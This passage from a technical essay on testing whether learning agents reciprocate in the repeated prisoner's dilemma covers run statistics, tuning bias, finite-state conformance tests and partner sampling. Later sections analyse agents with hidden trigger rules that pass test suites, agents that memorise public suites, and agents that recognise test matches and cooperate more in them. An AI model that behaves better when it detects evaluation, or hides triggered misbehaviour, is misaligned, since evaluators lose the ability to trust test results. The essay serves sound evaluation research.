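Differences in code can also affect results. The POLA paper reports that the original implementation of Coins always broke ties in favour of the red agent. It says that this and other bugs make Foerster and colleagues' Coins results irreproducible, including the finding that about 80% of the coins agents picked up were their own colour.

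### What an average conceals

The neural-network agents at f = 1.33 had an average reciprocity contrast of 0.34, but perhaps no individual agent was near that value. If a third of the runs had learned tit-for-tat and the rest always defected, the averages would be about the same. A partner would then gain by cooperating with a third of the agents, whereas it might not gain by cooperating with any of them if every agent had a contrast of 0.34.

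An even split between cooperation and defection can be just as hard to detect. The table compares two invented sets of ten runs. In each run, an agent plays against a copy of itself, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

| | Five runs play tit-for-tat, five always defect | All ten runs play lose-shift |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cooperation rate | 50% | 50% |
| Mean payoff per round | 2 | 2 |
| Median payoff per round | 2 | 2 |
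| Payoffs of individual runs | 3 or 1 | 2 |
| Reciprocating runs | 5 | 0 |

A published standard deviation sometimes shows that runs reached different outcomes. In Foerster and colleagues' experiments, two groups of independent learners both averaged −1.98 a round, with standard deviations of 0.14 and 0.00. One fully cooperative run and 49 that always defected would produce the first group's figures, so that group may well have included one cooperative run.

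LOLA with sampled gradients averaged −1.17 over 50 runs, with a standard deviation of 0.34. A pair's average payoff lies between −2 and −1, so a mean of −1.17 allows a standard deviation of at most 0.38. If the reported standard deviation is across pairs, most runs must have been close to full cooperation or full defection.

A plot with one point per run shows such splits. One axis can show the payoff in self-play and the other how much a partner gains by cooperating instead of defecting. Always defect, always cooperate and tit-for-tat then fall in different parts of the plot. The researcher can also report the share of runs that meet a definition of reciprocity chosen beforehand, such as a positive gain for the cooperating partner.

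Medians and interquartile means, which average only the middle half of the runs, reduce the effect of a few extreme results. They suit scores that vary continuously, but can hide failures when runs fall into two groups. If seven of ten runs score 3 and the three failed runs score 1, the mean is 2.4, the interquartile mean 2.8 and the median 3. The median would still be 3 with four failures, but 1 with six. Intervals around these figures are useful, but the individual scores and the share of runs that reciprocate should be reported first.

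### Intervals for a share of runs

Suppose seven of ten runs produce a reciprocator. The share among all possible runs of the method could easily be higher or lower than 70%. An exact 95% confidence interval, which excludes shares that would make the observed result too unlikely, runs from about 35% to about 93%. At the lower end, the probability of seven or more successes in ten is only 2.5%, and at the upper end, the probability of seven or fewer is also 2.5%.

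If a method produces reciprocity in three runs out of three, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate still extends down to 29%, the value of p at which p³ = 0.025. The method could therefore fail more often than it succeeds. The Melting Pot baselines had three runs per substrate, so even a perfect record would have left this much uncertainty.

| Reciprocating runs | Observed share | Exact 95% interval |
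|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 100% | 29–100% |
| 7 of 10 | 70% | 35–93% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 69–100% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 83–100% |
| 35 of 50 | 70% | 55–82% |
| 70 of 100 | 70% | 60–79% |

Putting the lower end of the interval above 90% would take 36 successes in 36 runs. That many runs is practical for Q-tables but often not for large networks. *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* uses the Wilson interval, an approximation that is usually narrower. It extends from 77% to 82% for 800 successes in 1,000 runs and from 40% to 89% for seven in ten, so the number of runs matters much more than the choice of formula.

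Comparisons between methods need even more runs. If one method succeeds in seven of ten runs and another in four of ten, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.37, so two equally reliable methods would often differ by that much.

Recent experiments are still small by this standard. Piche and colleagues (2025) trained language-model agents in eight runs, a minority of which produced greedy agents. Weis and colleagues (2026) used ten seeds for their main result and five random initializations for their experiment with pairs of extortionists trained by A2C. Whether cooperation lasted in those pairs depended on the seed. If two of the five pairs had returned to defection, the interval for the failure rate would be 5–85%.

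### Training runs and test episodes

Running more test episodes measures one agent's behavior more precisely, but it adds no information about what another training run would produce. Suppose a researcher trains three agents and tests each in 100 episodes. Two reciprocate in every episode and one never does. Treating the 300 episodes as independent gives an interval of 61–72% for the rate of reciprocation. But only three agents were trained, so the interval for how often training produces a reciprocating agent is 9–99%.

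For an average score over m runs with k episodes each, the standard error is

√(σ²_run / m + σ²_episode / (mk))

where σ_run measures how much the agents' true averages differ between runs and σ_episode how much one agent's score varies between episodes. If σ_run is 1 and σ_episode is 0.5, three runs of 100 episodes give a standard error of 0.58. Ten times as many episodes leave it at 0.58, while 12 runs of 25 episodes, the same total number, reduce it to 0.29.

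The kind of variation that matters depends on the claim. Someone about to use a particular trained agent needs to know how its behavior varies between episodes. The Melting Pot contest ranked finished agents, so the 80 episodes per scenario in its final measured the relevant variation. A claim that a method teaches reciprocity requires several training runs.

Two agents trained together count as one run, since each influenced the other's training. Cross-play results are not independent either. Ten runs provide 90 pairings between a first player from one run and a second player from another, but each agent appears in nine of them, so the two agents from one unusual run can affect 18 of the 90 results.

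### Tuning and the best run

If a method produces a reciprocator in only 20% of runs, the best of ten runs will be a reciprocator 89% of the time. A successful example therefore shows only that the method can produce one. Baker's remark that agents cooperated up to 60% more with an earlier partner "in some seeds" likewise shows only that this can happen, although his main results are averages over ten runs.

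Hyperparameter tuning can also bias reported results. If 20 settings all have a true success rate of 50% and each is run ten times, there is a 68% chance that at least one succeeds eight or more times. A researcher who reports that setting's result will overstate its reliability. Running the chosen setting again with new seeds, and reporting only those runs, removes the bias.

The published success rates for LOLA and POLA come from tuned settings. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* reports results for the settings that found tit-for-tat most often, after the researchers had adjusted LOLA's learning rates until the results stopped improving. This tuning gave LOLA a good chance to succeed, which strengthens the finding that it fails with the transformed table. But it also makes the success rates a poor guide to how an untuned method would perform.

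Weis and colleagues likewise searched over several A2C settings separately for each experiment and reported the best. The chosen learning rates ranged from 0.0005 to 0.005. Their results show that A2C can learn to cooperate with suitable settings, but not what share of settings work. Researchers can show that share by plotting the success rate over the whole range they tried.

Running new seeds does not correct for tuning on the test partners. For example, a tit-for-tat bot is no longer fully held out once a researcher has used it to choose the learning rate. Tuning therefore needs a separate set of partners, as with the strategy libraries.

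## What a finite set of test partners can and cannot establish

An agent that reciprocates with every partner in a test suite could still behave differently with a new partner. How much the test establishes depends on what else the tester knows, such as how much the agent can remember and where the test partners came from.

### The counting argument

Consider a deterministic agent that plays 50 rounds against each of ten deterministic bots.

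1. The agent's strategy prescribes a move for every series of partner moves it could have seen so far. Its own past moves follow from that series, so they add no further cases. A 50-round match allows 2⁵⁰ − 1 such histories, or about 10¹⁵.
2. One match shows what the agent does after 50 of these histories, one per round.
3. Repeating the match shows the same 50 again, because neither player makes random choices.
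4. Ten matches therefore cover at most 500 histories. (The exact maximum is 475, because the matches inevitably share some of their early histories.)
5. Without further assumptions, the agent's moves after those histories imply nothing about its moves after the others.

An agent could therefore play tit-for-tat after the tested histories and anything at all after the rest, and still pass.

Such an agent can follow quite a short rule. Against a tit-for-tat agent, the six bots introduced earlier for ten-round games produce only four different series of moves, which contain 27 of the 1,023 possible histories. An "early punisher", for example, could play tit-for-tat unless its partner changes its move during the first five rounds, in which case it defects for the rest of the game. None of the six bots makes such a change, so the early punisher's record is identical to tit-for-tat's. But if a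 partner defects once by mistake in round 3, the early punisher defects in every later round.

Without a limit on how complex the agent can be, a tester cannot rule out a contrived rule like the early punisher, though training may well be more likely to produce a simpler one. The early punisher needs twelve internal states, while tit-for-tat needs two. Odd behaviour can also arise because training rarely reached certain situations. The pricing algorithms of Eschenbaum and colleagues worked well along their usual path and unreliably elsewhere. Harper and colleagues' training produced handshakes that nobody had written.

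### Finite tests for agents with limited memory

A finite test can be sufficient if the number of internal states is limited. *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) defines a test suite as k-complete if every machine with at most k states that passes it behaves exactly like the specification. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (2024) traces the idea to Edward Moore (1956) and Frederick Hennie.

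Chow (1978), in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, gave a general recipe, now known as the W-method. Applied to an agent, it works as follows:

1. Write down the machine that the agent is supposed to be, with n states, and choose an upper limit m for the number of states the agent might really have.
2. Find series of partner moves that lead the machine to each of its states and through each of its transitions.
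3. Find a set W of short series that makes any two of its states respond differently.
4. Play each series from step 2, followed by every possible run of up to m − n extra moves, followed by each series in W. Restart the agent before each game.

If every reply is correct and the agent has no more than m states, it will respond correctly to any series of moves, however long.

Tit-for-tat has one state in which it is about to cooperate and one in which it is about to defect. If the agent has at most two states, three games are enough.

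| Partner's moves | Tit-for-tat's moves |
|---|---|
| C C | C C |
| D C C | C D C |
| D D C | C D D |

No other machine with one or two states gives these replies. The early punisher fails the second game because it defects in round 3. The three games total eight rounds, yet they detect an agent that passed 60 rounds with the six bots.

The extra moves matter because they can catch what Chow calls transfer errors, where a machine gives the right output but moves to the wrong next state. Grim trigger is tit-for-tat with a single transfer error, since it stays in the defecting state when its partner cooperates. A partner that plays C D D C takes a tit-for-tat agent through all four of its transitions, but grim trigger gives the same replies, C C D D, and the two don't differ until round 5. Estimating an agent's reply to each outcome once can therefore miss the error. In one of Chow's trials,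 the 48 test sequences needed for a five-state module of a process control system revealed a subtle error that a test of every transition could have missed.

The three games for tit-for-tat are not enough if the agent might have a third state. Suppose it retaliates until its partner cooperates again, then cooperates forever. It would pass all three games, although a partner could exploit it after one reconciliation. A partner that plays D C D C would expose it in round 4. Allowing for a third state doubles the number of games to six, and each further state doubles it again.

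| Maximum number of states | Games needed for tit-for-tat | General upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 8 |
| 3 | 6 | 16 |
| 12 | 3,072 | 8,192 |
| 22 | 3.1 million | 8.4 million |
| 32 | 3.2 billion | 8.6 billion |

The last column uses the bound n² · i^(m − n + 1) from *Complete Requirements-based Testing with Finite State Machines* (2021). Here i, the number of possible inputs, is two. A refinement called the H-method usually needs significantly fewer tests, but *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines* describes the step that causes the exponential growth as unavoidable.

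A finite set of test partners can miss behavior that only a rare series of moves triggers. Suppose an agent plays tit-for-tat unless its partner's first 20 moves match one particular series, after which it always defects. This agent needs only about two dozen states, but a partner that moves at random would trigger the defection about once in a million games.

No finite test suite can catch every faulty machine if the machines can be of any size. *Intrinsic Properties of Complete Test Suites* (2015) proves this by constructing a faulty machine that passes the suite. The machine has *n*(*l* + 1) states, where *n* is the number of states in the specification and *l* is the length of the shortest test that no other test extends. For tit-for-tat, which has two states, and tests of 50 rounds, this gives 102 states. An agent that plays tit-for-tat for 50 rounds and then always defects would also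 pass, and it needs fewer states.

### Whether trained agents have a usable limit

Some agents, such as Q-learners with one round of memory and the lookup tables of Harper and colleagues, are designed to distinguish only a small number of cases. A tester can check every case, but reading the agent's table is easier.

A recurrent network also has finitely many states, because the computer stores its memory in a finite number of bits. Peleska (2008) makes this point about hardware in general and adds that the limit is far too large for practical equivalence testing. A memory of 64 32-bit numbers could take 2²⁰⁴⁸ values. The W-method is impractical even if the tester allows for far fewer states. According to *New Fault Domains*, each additional yes-or-no variable can double the number of states. Ten such variables would turn a two-state machine into one with 2,048 states, and the W-method's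 test suite for tit-for-tat would then need about 10⁶¹⁶ games.

A trained network may use far fewer states than it could store. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) describes using conformance tests to check machines that a learning algorithm has inferred from a system's behaviour. A tester could check a machine extracted from a recurrent network this way, but the limit on the network's memory would then be another hypothesis about the agent.

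*New Fault Domains* proposes replacing the limit on the number of states with the assumption that every state lies within k moves of one the tester knows how to reach. This is more realistic for software because it allows many more hidden states, but a test with a small k would still miss the 20-move lock.

A transformer, by contrast, can take the record of the whole match as input, as long as it fits in the context window, so it can respond differently to every history. For a 50-round match, the tester would have to cover all 10¹⁵ histories.

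A designer can limit the number of possible inputs by showing the network only the last k rounds. With two rounds there are 21 possible inputs, including the shorter records at the start of a match, and a tester can try them all. With ten rounds there are about 1.4 million, which is still feasible for a small network. This assumes that the network is deterministic and receives no other input, such as the round number.

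### What a random sample of partners guarantees

A tester can avoid assumptions about memory by drawing partners at random and claiming only a limit on how often the agent fails. If the agent fails with a fraction p of the partners in the distribution, the probability that ten independent draws include no failure is (1 − p)¹⁰. This equals 5% when p is about 0.26, so after ten successes the failure rate could still be 26% at 95% confidence. (This bound is one-sided; the two-sided intervals used earlier for training runs would put the limit at 31%.) Reducing the limit to 5% takes 59 partners without a failure, and 1% takes 299.

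The bound holds however complicated the agent is. It limits how often the agent fails with partners from the distribution, whereas the counting argument concerns whether the agent ever fails. An agent could misbehave after most of the 10¹⁵ histories but hardly ever reach those histories with these partners.

Ten bots that a researcher chose by hand are not a random sample, so the bound doesn't apply to them. It also doesn't cover partners from a distribution other than the one sampled. Suppose a tester draws 1,000 memory-one partners with uniformly random probabilities, as Weis and colleagues did in training. Passing this test would be strong evidence about how the agent treats random players in general. But near-copies of tit-for-tat make up only about one draw in 100,000, so an agent that mistreated all of them and treated everyone else well would still have a 99% chance of passing.

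A weaker guarantee still holds if future partners are not too different from those in the test distribution. If no partner is more than w times as common in deployment as in the test distribution, the failure rate in deployment is at most w times the rate in the test distribution. With w = 5, the 5% limit from 59 successes becomes 25%. If deployment includes partners that the test distribution could never produce, no finite w exists and the guarantee no longer holds.

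Tešić and colleagues similarly argue that scores for separate categories of task carry over only to collections with the same categories and the same difficulty within each. In a market or an online game, partners may also choose whom to play. If they seek out agents they can exploit, an agent with weaknesses will meet such partners more often after deployment than in a sample drawn beforehand, and the sample will underestimate its failure rate.

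### Facts that cannot be learned without cost

Some uncertainty remains because testing a partner can change its behaviour. For example, defecting is the only way to distinguish an unconditional cooperator from a grim-trigger player, but if the partner plays grim trigger, the defection permanently ends cooperation.

de Farias and Megiddo, in *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment*, study this problem for algorithms that choose among several given strategies, which they call experts. The usual standard for such algorithms is regret, the difference between what the player earned and what the best expert would have earned against the same sequence of opponent moves. In the prisoner's dilemma this is misleading, because different strategies provoke different moves. An agent that always cooperates with a tit-for-tat player earns 30 in ten rounds. Against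 the same ten cooperative moves, constant defection would have earned 50, so the agent's regret is 20. But if it had really defected throughout, tit-for-tat would have retaliated and the agent would have earned 14. A tester who evaluates an agent against recorded partner moves makes the same mistake if the score is based on payoffs.

De Farias and Megiddo's algorithm follows each expert for many rounds at a time and rates it by its average payoff over those rounds. Their proof that the algorithm eventually does as well as the best expert requires the opponent to be "flexible", meaning that following an expert for long enough leads to the same expected average payoff whatever happened beforehand. Tit-for-tat is flexible with respect to always cooperating and always defecting, because an agent that starts cooperating after any history soon earns 3 a round.

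Grim trigger fails this condition. Constant cooperation earns 3 a round against it if the agent has never defected, and 0 otherwise. If the algorithm chooses between always cooperating and always defecting, it will almost surely try defection eventually. After that, defecting is the better expert, and the algorithm settles at 1 a round, a third of what constant cooperation would have earned from the start. The algorithm still meets the weaker guarantee that de Farias and Megiddo prove for every opponent, because its earnings are compared only with what each expert earned while the algorithm was following it.

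In a later paper, *Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoffs for Experts Algorithms in Reactive Environments*, de Farias and Megiddo conclude that in some environments every non-trivial learning algorithm must make such fatal mistakes, which are therefore not necessarily a weakness of the algorithm. They also remark that flexibility holds when the environment reacts as a finite automaton. Grim trigger is a finite automaton with two states, so the remark needs the earlier paper's condition that play can't get permanently trapped in different sets of states depending on the past.

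Probes other than defection can also lead to losses. *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games* describes an environment in which the player incurs no loss as long as it keeps repeating its first action, whichever of the two it chose. Any sensible learner soon tries both actions and incurs a large loss.

These results make a low score against a grim-trigger bot harder to interpret, because the agent may be greedy or may have made a single reasonable probe. As the calculation for Melting Pot showed, whether probing is worthwhile depends on how many unforgiving partners the agent should expect.

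Unlike the agent, the tester can usually restart the other player and try a different series of moves. The tester can see how a grim-trigger agent responds to a first defection only once per match, so repeating the test requires a new match. If the agent remembers earlier matches, the tester loses this advantage, because after provoking the agent, the tester can no longer observe how it would have treated the same partner unprovoked.

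### Disposition and best reply

An agent may cooperate with reciprocators because it responds to cooperation with cooperation, or because it has calculated that defection would earn it less. Both kinds of agent behave the same way with a firm reciprocator. To see where they differ, suppose the partner plays generous tit-for-tat and forgives each defection with probability q. The table gives the best reply and the long-run payoffs per round.

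| Partner's forgiveness q | Best reply | Agent earns | Partner earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | Always cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| 0.4 | Alternate between D and C | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| 0.8 | Always defect | 4.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | Always defect | 5 | 0 |

A tit-for-tat agent would cooperate with all of these partners, and both players would earn 3. A suite containing only constant defectors and partners with q below 1/3 can't distinguish this agent from one that plays the best reply. Including the more forgiving partners would distinguish them, although neither agent would exploit anyone who retaliates firmly.

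Even a test with an always-cooperate bot may not reveal that an agent would exploit a weak partner, because an agent that expects many grim-trigger players may find it too risky to defect. The same agent would defect if it learned in some other way that its partner was weak.

A more direct test changes the agent's incentives but not the partner's rule. The tester can announce the last round of a match with a tit-for-tat bot. An agent that plays the best reply will cooperate until then and defect in the last round, where it earns 5 instead of 3, whereas a tit-for-tat agent will cooperate to the end. The tester can also tell the agent that its partner can't retaliate. Language models can read such information in their instructions, but a small network that receives only the last moves has no input for it, so the tester has to infer the network's disposition from its play with a wider range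 of partners.

How much the distinction matters depends on the agent's future partners. If they can all retaliate, an agent that calculates correctly may be good enough. Even then, its calculation can make it vulnerable, as it did for the adaptive agents that other agents learned to extort.

### Public suites and recognizable tests

A suite loses much of its value once agents have trained on it. A deterministic agent needs to store at most 475 moves to pass the ten-bot test, which is easy for a modern network. The agent could also identify each bot from the bot's first few moves and then play a prepared reply. Telling ten bots apart takes at least four rounds, because each round reveals one of only two moves. In 2004, the Southampton programs used opening moves in the same way to recognize one another.

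Teams can still tailor an agent to a test with secret bots if the rest of the test is public. The 2023 Melting Pot contest kept most of its final scenarios hidden, but teams knew the four game worlds, and the winner tailored its hand-written rules to those worlds.

It is hard to be sure that any classic strategy is held out from a language model, because the training text may describe tit-for-tat and Axelrod's tournaments. Piche and colleagues (2025) renamed the moves, which makes the game harder to recognize from its vocabulary, but a model could still recognize a prisoner's dilemma from the payoffs.

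An agent may also behave differently because it recognizes a test. Suppose it recognizes 80% of test matches and reciprocates in all of those, but in only half of all other matches. It will reciprocate in 90% of test matches and 50% of ordinary matches. A larger sample would only measure the 90% more precisely. The sampling bound fails because the agent can distinguish test matches from ordinary ones.

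In the ablation by Weis and colleagues (2026), agents defected once they knew in advance who their partner was, which shows that recognition can change what agents learn. However, those agents were recognizing types of partner, not whether a match was a test.

Testers can remove some of the cues that reveal a test by varying the match length, adding occasional errors and generating new partners for each test. They can also present the same series of moves in two settings, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary use. If a deterministic agent replies differently in the two settings, something other than the moves must have influenced it. When a network's only input is the moves, the setting can't affect it directly. The remaining risk is that the bots play in a recognizable way.

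### Searching for a partner that exposes a failure

A single partner with which the agent fails to reciprocate disproves the claim that it always reciprocates. A tester can search for such a partner by using the agent's replies to decide which partner to try next, instead of fixing the suite in advance. This can take far fewer games than random sampling, because each result narrows down where to look.

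A tester can easily find the early punisher by starting with a partner that cooperates for ten rounds and changing one of its moves at a time. Changing any of the first five moves makes the agent defect for the rest of the game, so half of the ten single changes reveal this behavior.

The search's goal must match the kind of failure being tested for. A selfish learner, like those that Lerer and Peysakhovich trained against frozen agents, tries only to increase its own payoff. Against the early punisher, it would do best in a long game by cooperating steadily, so it would reveal no weakness. To find excessive punishment, the search could maximize the number of rounds in which the agent defects but tit-for-tat would cooperate. A search for unconditional cooperation would need another goal, such as maximizing the number of the partner's defections that go unanswered.

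Algorithms for learning automata combine search with the finite tests described earlier. The best-known, L*, builds a hypothesis about the machine, here the agent, and then checks whether it is correct. According to *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata*, a common way to check is to run a conformance test. If a prediction is wrong, the algorithm uses that counterexample to revise the hypothesis. The counterexample is a partner with which the agent behaved differently than the hypothesis predicted. If the tests find no counterexample, the hypothesis is correct as long as the agent has no more states than the tests allow for.

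Search works poorly when there are no partial signs of failure. If an agent with the 20-move lock plays normal tit-for-tat until the last move of the series, a tester has to try about 500,000 series on average. If the agent reacted visibly to each correct move, 21 games would be enough. An unsuccessful search is therefore weak evidence that an agent has no fault, unless the tester knows that the method can find similar faults. The tester can check this by hiding known faults in other agents and counting how many the search finds.

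An adaptive search also avoids the problem of leaked suites, because it creates partners after the agent's training has ended. This advantage lasts only until developers retrain the agent on the failures. The agent may then handle those partners correctly but fail with similar ones, so testers have to repeat the search on the new version.

Searching for partners that make an agent fail doesn't show how common they are. If an agent fails with one partner in 10,000, a random sample of 299 will miss the failure 97% of the time, while a search may find it quickly. Such a failure may hardly matter when partners arrive at random, but rivals who profit from it can run the same search as the tester and, once they find a partner that causes it, use that partner in every match.
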